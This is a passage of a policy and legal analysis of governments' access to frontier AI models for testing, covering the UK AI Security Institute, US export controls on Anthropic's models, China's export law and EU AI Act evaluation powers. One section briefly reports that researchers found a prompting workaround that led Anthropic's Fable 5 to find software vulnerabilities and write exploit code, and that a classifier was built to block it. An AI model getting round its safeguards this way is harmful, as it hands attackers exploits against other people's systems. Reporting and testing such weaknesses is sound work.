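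The letter confirms that AISI lacked the model but doesn't really explain why. It implies that Anthropic treated AISI like everyone else abroad, but AISI's arrangements are meant to give it access to models before almost anyone else. In April, AISI received Mythos Preview when no other foreign government had it for testing. In the passages the press quoted, De Zoete did not say whether Anthropic made the decision alone or at the US government's request.

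On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York. During the trip, he also proposed a leading role for AISI in AI safety. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

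On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan announced that the government had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

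### Where the accounts conflict

The US official told Politico that holding models back for American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and it had tested Anthropic's models in April and June. Bloomberg described the request as a change of US policy.

Both could be right if the policy concerns the order of testing. OpenAI already gives American testers early access, so they may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before the public release. The American review of Mythos 5.1 may have continued past the launch. But no such policy had previously kept a major model from AISI, so the administration had probably either introduced it recently or begun to apply it more strictly. Outsiders cannot check because, according to Semafor, the administration has declined to publish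 its AI security framework.

It is also unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Early coverage said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and British officials blamed protectionism among companies. After Politico's report, the White House looked like the more likely source of the decision, and Stan relays Politico's statement that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. This fits Anthropic's announcement that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. But Anthropic has not explained its decision, and it may not have needed a specific request after the US directive of June.

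The extent of the interruption is uncertain too. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan's word "retain" suggests that it had not. An anonymous official confirmed that the White House had made the request. It is less certain whether AISI missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because ITPro could not get confirmation from either company. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI's director has acknowledged missing.

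Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, but that figure is the time between two news stories, Politico's on 24 September and The Telegraph's on 11 October. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The date of the White House's request would be a better starting point than either the launch or Politico's report, but nobody has published it.

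It is also unclear how much access AISI regained. In press accounts of his speech, Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, not Mythos 5.1. Gemini is a Google model, but Politico had described a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan told Bloomberg he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit). The access was negotiated, and the White House can change its mind again.

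### The promised bill

British governments have discussed a law on frontier AI since 2024. That September, according to the Tony Blair Institute, the new Labour government was drafting a bill that press reports expected to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Making only the Seoul pledges law would not necessarily have given AISI a right to test models, since those pledges concern how companies manage their own risks.

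The government then became less definite. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, wrote in 2025 that ministers had promised in their response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* to give the institute a statutory basis. But in July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked directly about statutory powers for AISI and said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This approach works for a hospital's diagnostic software but does little about a model's dangerous abilities before release, when no one is using it yet.

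In January 2026 a speaker in the Lords complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). A Lords debate in June included a call to put principles such as transparency and accountability into law (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Narayan told MPs on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but pointed out that AISI was already getting recent frontier models before deployment (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Two months later, this early access was a weaker reason to delay legislation.

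On 18 November, Liam Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the most detailed proposal. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, and the second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or forbid a model's deployment (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

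Keeping the regulator separate is meant to preserve AISI's relationship with developers, but may only partly do so. AISI would still supply technical evidence for decisions about acceptable risk, so a company that expected this evidence to delay a launch would have reason to treat AISI's staff as the regulator's investigators. The committee could reply that voluntary cooperation had just failed anyway. Some developers may also mind regulation less than this argument assumes. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

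At the start of December 2026, the government had not introduced such a bill. On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that he would chair a Cabinet committee on AI, and called for international agreement on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that he has "asked" companies to be transparent and is offering AISI's help with independent evaluation. It does not mention a power to test models. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but that bill sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers.

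### What a statute could have changed in September

A British testing law would have helped most with the models launched on 22 September. If it had banned the sale of frontier models in Britain until AISI had tested them, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to either share Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI or delay their British launch. Politico described the White House's message as a request. A company can more easily refuse its own government's request if it can cite a legal duty in another country, and a large market there gives it a commercial reason to refuse.

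The same law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Parliament could write a broader law covering every frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain, wherever it sells the model. Anthropic would then have broken British law by withholding Mythos 5.1, and Britain could have fined its London office. But the company could object that Britain was regulating an American product supplied only to Americans, and a fine would not have given AISI the model.

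Neither law would have worked if Washington had replaced its request with a binding order, because Anthropic would have followed it. Britain could still have kept an untested model off its market, but British companies would then have been unable to use it, including those that wanted it to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did.

Parliament could fix the lack of information without consent from anyone abroad. It could require ministers to report regularly, in confidence to a committee if necessary, which developers had given AISI early access and which had refused. MPs would then not have to rely on newspapers to learn that AISI had not had early access to a model. The report would not give AISI access to any more models, and developers would lose some of the discretion they value.

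## Can the developer's home state block a foreign government's tests?

The United States can block most foreign tests of closed American models, because the companies that supply the models would face criminal penalties at home if they disobeyed. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreigner use two of its models without a licence. Lawyers dispute whether export law gives the department power over people who only send questions to a model. One customer sued over this question but dropped its case after the department withdrew the order.

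### How American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". In export law, "technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so emailing a blueprint abroad can be an export.

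An exporter first has to determine whether an item is subject to the regulations. They cover almost everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They do not cover software and information that a company has published for anyone to use, so they generally stop applying to an open-weight model once it is released.

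Most items subject to the regulations can still go to a country like Britain without a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and whether an item needs a licence usually depends on its entry on the list and its destination. Other rules require a licence based on the recipient and the purpose. For example, an ordinary computer needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a Chinese military-intelligence service.

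The controls still apply after the item leaves the country. If an American company sends controlled software to a laboratory in London, sending it on to Paris is a re-export and may need its own licence. Moving the software to a new user within Britain is an in-country transfer, which the rules can also restrict.

Under the deemed-export rule, which Lawfare explains in an article on the Anthropic order, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if the release happens inside the United States. The term "foreign person" excludes American citizens and permanent residents but includes foreign governments and their agencies, so it covers AISI, including its San Francisco office.

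BIS normally publishes changes to its rules. To act faster, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for specified exports from then on. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the public may never see the text.

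### The rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office, was the first American attempt to control frontier models as a class. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the export control list, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since requiring a licence for them would achieve little if foreigners could download something better.

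Companies would have needed a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to almost any country, but the rule made an exception for trusted recipients in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany. It did not restrict queries, which leave the weights on the developer's computers, so a foreign official could still have used a covered model through an API.

The rule's main requirements never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests the formal repeal may have come later than the announcement. In practice, companies no longer had to treat frontier model weights as a listed item.

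After the Diffusion rule was withdrawn, Commerce still had the 2018 Act, the rules on dangerous recipients and uses, and the power to send is-informed letters. Under the rule, developers and allies could at least know in advance which models were covered. Without it, an ally could find out that a model was off limits only when the developer received a letter.

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" for early access, as S&P Global (2026) reports. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the US government gets its preview before anyone else and that the threshold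 for covered models is classified. A foreign institute therefore can't tell whether the framework covers a model it hopes to test.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one, and their report reached the government.

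Accounts conflict on how much this mattered. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that every model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported an emergency order. CAISI may have changed its mind, or the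 decision may have depended on other evidence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company risked criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

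The order took effect at once, and Anthropic switched off both models worldwide but kept its other models available. Checking users' nationality at login would not have been enough to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies have built models into their own software, and that a foreign contractor may use such a tool without knowing which model it runs on.

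Commerce partly relented on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 still required a licence, as Mayer Brown notes. By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and stops the main model from answering them. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

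Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, but on conditions. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

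Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It was still discussing foreign partners with the government, although a licence was no longer required. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as blocking allies from the world's most powerful models.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The Act expressly allows Commerce to impose them by informing a company that it needs a licence, so using a letter was not itself a problem.

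However, section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is-informed" letters do not need one. That may be a good answer for other letters, but the lack of review weakens the case under section 4817 unless the government had already identified this kind of model as an emerging technology.

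The other source is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that spies can steal or rent an account in London as easily as one in Shanghai, but that argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service with military uses. The rule's drafters named particular countries, so it is doubtful that they intended such broad controls.

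Both sections require an item to export. Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as something it could control, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. To count as "technology", a model must be information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to Mayer Brown the letter does not identify any such item.

The most serious objection is that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Anthropic. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this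 power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes propose a bill just to settle a dispute over existing law, and a bill that has not passed doesn't change the law.

Commerce might have done better to focus on a model's answers. A user in another country receives the answer to a question, and if it contains controlled information, such as details of missile guidance, the company has arguably exported that information. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this theory doesn't fit the letter. Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole, without naming any controlled information they might reveal. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that the mere possibility of access to information is not a release.

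Commerce could also have added the models to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using a category that BIS keeps for items it has not yet classified, and publishing technical criteria so that all developers can tell whether their models are covered. This would have answered the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company in a private letter. It would also have established that a model is a controlled item, though Commerce would probably still have had to show that letting a foreigner put questions to a model counts as exporting it.

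### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic objected to the order but complied and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It told the court that it had instantly lost the model central to its development work, and called the harm "existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

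Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and under the law on international economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It had few other types of claim available, because Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency action. A plaintiff has to show that Commerce went beyond what the law allows or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted unreasonably.

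Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the case produced no judgment on whether Commerce can control access to a model. A developer that receives a similar letter will be able to make the same arguments, but it will also have the same reasons to settle quickly.

### Three tests

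The practical difference between the older doctrine and Lutnick's letter depends on where the tester is and what the developer provides. Suppose AISI wants to test a closed American model in three ways.

In the first test, an official in London sends queries to the model, which runs on computers in Virginia. Under the older doctrine this is not an export, because neither the weights nor the source code leaves Virginia, and the developer needs no licence. Switching off the safeguards for the official would not change that. However, an official testing for weapons knowledge is trying to get answers that may themselves be controlled, so a more effective test is more likely to produce an answer that needs a licence. Under the letter's reading, the developer needs a licence before the official sends any query, even one unrelated to weapons.

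In the second test, a British member of AISI's staff does the same work from the San Francisco office. Under the older doctrine, queries again require no licence. The deemed-export rule could matter if the developer's engineers showed her source code or explained in detail how they had trained the model. Even then, the developer would need a licence only if that information was controlled for Britain, and the list has had no separate entry for frontier models since May 2025.

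Under Lutnick's letter, a foreign AISI tester working in San Francisco needs to be covered by a licence, although she and the model are both in the United States. AISI could try giving the work to an American colleague, who is not a foreign person, but this might not help because the developer would still be providing the model to AISI, an agency of a foreign government. Working from San Francisco therefore does not put AISI's testers in the same legal position as CAISI's.

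In the third test, the developer copies the weights to a secure government facility in Britain. This is an export on any reading, since a complete copy of the software leaves the country. But between May 2025 and June 2026 the developer probably did not need a licence, because the weights were not on the list in practice and Britain is a close ally. The obstacle was that no developer wanted to hand over its most valuable property. Under the Diffusion rule, the exception for allies might also have covered the transfer. Under the letter, the developer needs a licence to send the weights, and passing them on to another British agency or a French institute would need further permission.

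The weights are the hardest of the three to obtain and the hardest for the US government to take back. An order to the developer would end the first two tests within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers. If the weights were already in Britain, AISI could keep using them unless the United States persuaded the British government to stop. American officials know this, which gives them a reason to refuse the transfer.

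### Whether government testers were exempt in June

There is no published record of Commerce exempting foreign government testers between 12 and 30 June, and the public evidence suggests that it did not. The original order covered every foreign person. Export law has a standing exception for agencies of cooperating governments, including Britain's, but the military-intelligence rule Lutnick cited removes nearly all such exceptions. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 from that day, but a British tester at AISI apparently could not.

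The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and his officials spent the weekend after the order pressing the White House to restore British access. A single anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The reported request was for British users in general, and it is unclear whether anyone asked separately for AISI.

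The order came too late to prevent AISI's main tests. Anthropic named AISI among the organisations that had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But testers also need access afterwards, particularly when a developer changes the safeguards they have tested. In its account of the new classifier, Anthropic credits CAISI with testing it and mentions no foreign government. AISI may have had no chance to check the new safeguards before Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide.

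A foreign institute could also have regained access through an export licence. The developer, as the exporter, would normally apply to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would review the application. The House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and how long a decision would take. They wanted an answer by 26 June, the day he announced the first exemptions. No source reports that Anthropic obtained a licence for a foreign institute, and the controls ended before an ordinary application would likely have been approved.

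### Orders and requests

The US government can get much the same result by asking developers, without issuing an order. DW reports that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, called it a short-term step, and gave the government the partners' names. It was under no licence requirement and faced no penalty for refusing. In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI.

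A testing law abroad can give a company a reason to refuse a request, but not an order like Lutnick's. But a request also has disadvantages for the testing state. An order has a date, a text and a stated legal basis, even if the text is private. Companies can apply for licences under it, customers can sue, and members of Congress can ask which statute it relies on. It also has a clear end, as Lutnick's letter of 30 June showed. A request may have none of these. AISI cannot apply for an exception to a request that the White House has not published, and the British government may not know about the request until the press reports it.

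The June order has also made later requests harder to refuse. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Anthropic has another reason to agree, because Commerce can reimpose its controls if the company does not coordinate future releases.

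Some of this pressure depends on the legal claim that remote access is an export, which may be wrong. If a court rejected that claim, Commerce could no longer back its requests by threatening another letter like the one in June, though it could still control the weights. The government could also put pressure on a company in other ways, such as through federal contracts, and Congress could restore Commerce's power within months by passing the bill on remote access. A favourable ruling would therefore probably not protect a testing state for long.

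American policy could also change in the other direction. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, and within three weeks Commerce went from banning all foreign access to requiring no licence. The change helped foreign users of Fable 5, but it helps a testing institute less, because the institute has to hire staff and prepare tests months before a model is ready, without knowing whether it will get the model.

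### China's powers over its own models

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, would also let its government block foreign tests, and on paper it avoids some of the American difficulties. It covers services as well as goods, technology and related technical data, and it treats a Chinese company's supply of a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual as an export. If the government placed a model under control, it would have a stronger basis than Commerce for restricting queries from London, because answering them is a service to a foreigner.

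The Chinese government can restrict exports of items it hasn't listed. It can place temporary controls on an item for up to two years, or notify a company that a particular export may endanger national security, after which the company has to apply for a licence. Such a notice resembles an American is-informed letter, but a Chinese developer has much less chance than an American one of overturning it in court.

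A separate Chinese catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including systems that recommend content to users based on their data. The change gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm, and ByteDance said it would comply. In January 2026, in a case closer to frontier AI, the commerce ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on exports and overseas investment.

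Neither case was about testing, and China is not publicly known to have used these powers to stop a foreign government from testing a model or a developer from publishing its weights. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. Woodward and Rogoyski record that AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on the 23rd. Unless the weights came out early, the testers must have used a model that Moonshot was still running itself or had chosen to share with them. Beijing could have told the company to refuse, but it may not have wanted to, because free Chinese models attract users around the world and a poor result in a Western test does China little harm.

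China's incentives could change if a Chinese model became the best in the world at breaking into computer systems. The Chinese government would then have much the same reasons as the US government to keep the model from foreigners, and could order the developer not to publish the weights. Foreign testers could still study the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but they would need Beijing's permission to test the new one.

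## What can the European Commission demand under the AI Act?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to give it access to a frontier model, and to fine the company if it refuses. AISI lacks this power. It comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and the AI Office exercises it for the Commission. But most of the Act's duties begin only when a company offers a model in the EU, so the Commission has little authority over a model before its launch, or over one offered only outside the EU.

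### Which companies the Act covers

The Act places its duties on "providers", companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply counts too. The Act therefore covers a Californian company from the day it first lets Spanish customers query its model, even if it has no office in Europe.

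The Act goes further for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. It covers a foreign provider of a system if someone uses the system's output in the EU. This rule does not apply to models, so a foreign developer doesn't take on the duties for models merely because someone in the EU reads its model's output.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* sets out. The AI Office can then send its demands to the representative instead of the provider. Later paragraphs of *Article 54* require the representative to resign, and to tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. The provider would then need a new representative before it could lawfully launch another model in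 the EU, and few firms would want to represent a provider that had just been reported. Providers of open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice include every frontier model. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

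Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. A company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying (*Article 55*).

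The developer runs or commissions these tests. Article 55 does not require a developer to let a government test the model before launch or to wait for approval, so the Commission cannot delay a launch simply by working slowly. To run its own tests, the Commission has to use its separate enforcement powers (*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act).

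### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and uses its formal powers when those are not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), can also ask the Commission to obtain information that the panel needs for its work. At least a third of the panel's members must agree to this.

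The Commission must tell the provider the legal basis and purpose of its request, exactly what it wants, the deadline, and the possible fines. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request, but the provider cannot insist on one. Lawyers can answer on the provider's behalf, although the provider remains responsible for what they send. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

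The Commission can use this power to obtain a developer's unpublished test results and its records of how it protects a model. To have the model tested by someone other than the developer, the Commission has to use Article 92.

### Evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. A systemic-risk investigation will often follow a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, which the panel can issue by simple majority. But the Act doesn't require an alert or an earlier request for information before such an investigation, so in an emergency the Commission could evaluate the model without waiting for either.

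Article 92 allows the Commission access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July and in force since 10 August, lists what the Commission may ask for, including the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also specify how fast the model must respond and require the developer to turn off logging so that the company doesn't see the test questions. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which presumably include the filters that stop a public model from answering dangerous questions.

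The Commission has much more formal power than AISI, since it can issue a binding decision specifying which safeguards the developer must switch off. But employee-level access may be less useful without the employees' willing help.

A provider might challenge the rules on weights because the Act mentions APIs and source code but not weights, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself powers that the legislature withheld. The Commission would answer that source code is only an example of "appropriate technical means". That seems the more natural reading, but no court has ruled on it. An evaluator could also examine the weights on the developer's own machines, which would worry the company less than sending a copy to the Commission.

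The Commission has to give the provider its reasons, a deadline, and the conditions of access. If it appoints outside experts to run the tests, it has to consider whether they have worked for any AI developer in the past 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert it considers biased. The 12-month rule protects providers from testers with ties to their competitors, but it may make it harder to use some of the most experienced testers, because developers are the main customers for such work. The experts must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78. A provider can challenge the access decision in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties it has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

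The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that the developer had broken any other rule.

An American export order would put the developer in a harder position. If the Commission had requested access to Fable 5 during the June restrictions, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply. The AI Act has no express exemption for a company in that situation, but the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct and must keep the fine proportionate. Anthropic could fairly have argued that it deserved a small fine or none, though the Commission would still not have had access to the model.

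### Restriction and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can request that the provider comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. If an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market, or recall it.

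The provision that lets the Commission enforce compliance does not mention Article 55, which sets out the safety duties. If a developer's safeguards are poor, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model before it can request better ones under Article 93. A developer that refused access would delay that step, but could be fined. The Act attaches no separate condition to restriction or withdrawal, so the Commission could in theory request these without an evaluation. It would probably want one anyway, since it would have to persuade a court that taking a widely used product off the market was necessary.

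Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Act also gives providers the general procedural rights of EU product law, which normally include an opportunity to be heard before a measure takes effect. A provider that ignores a measure risks a fine.

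The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that a breach of the Act by the provider appears likely at first sight. These measures are probably the part of the regulation most open to challenge, because the Act asked the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that an emergency ban is a new power.

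Withdrawal works well for a closed model, because the developer can turn off European access, but it has little effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a model provider for breaking its duties, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing a measure it has requested, or denying access to a model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some press reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, give a maximum of 7 per cent, but that figure applies to other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited AI practices.

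The Commission first has to send the company its preliminary findings. The implementing regulation then gives the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The company also has a right to the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file under a confidentiality agreement. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

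The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine. If the company has no assets in the EU, the Commission would have trouble collecting, much as Ofcom did with 4chan.

### The AI Office's staff

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before August that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. ENISA, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model, supports the Commission on cybersecurity. Forty people can read documents from a dozen developers and meet with them regularly, but they probably could not also run deep tests of several frontier models a year with employee-level access to each. The Commission is therefore likely to depend on outside experts for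 most evaluations.

### Models that are not on the EU market

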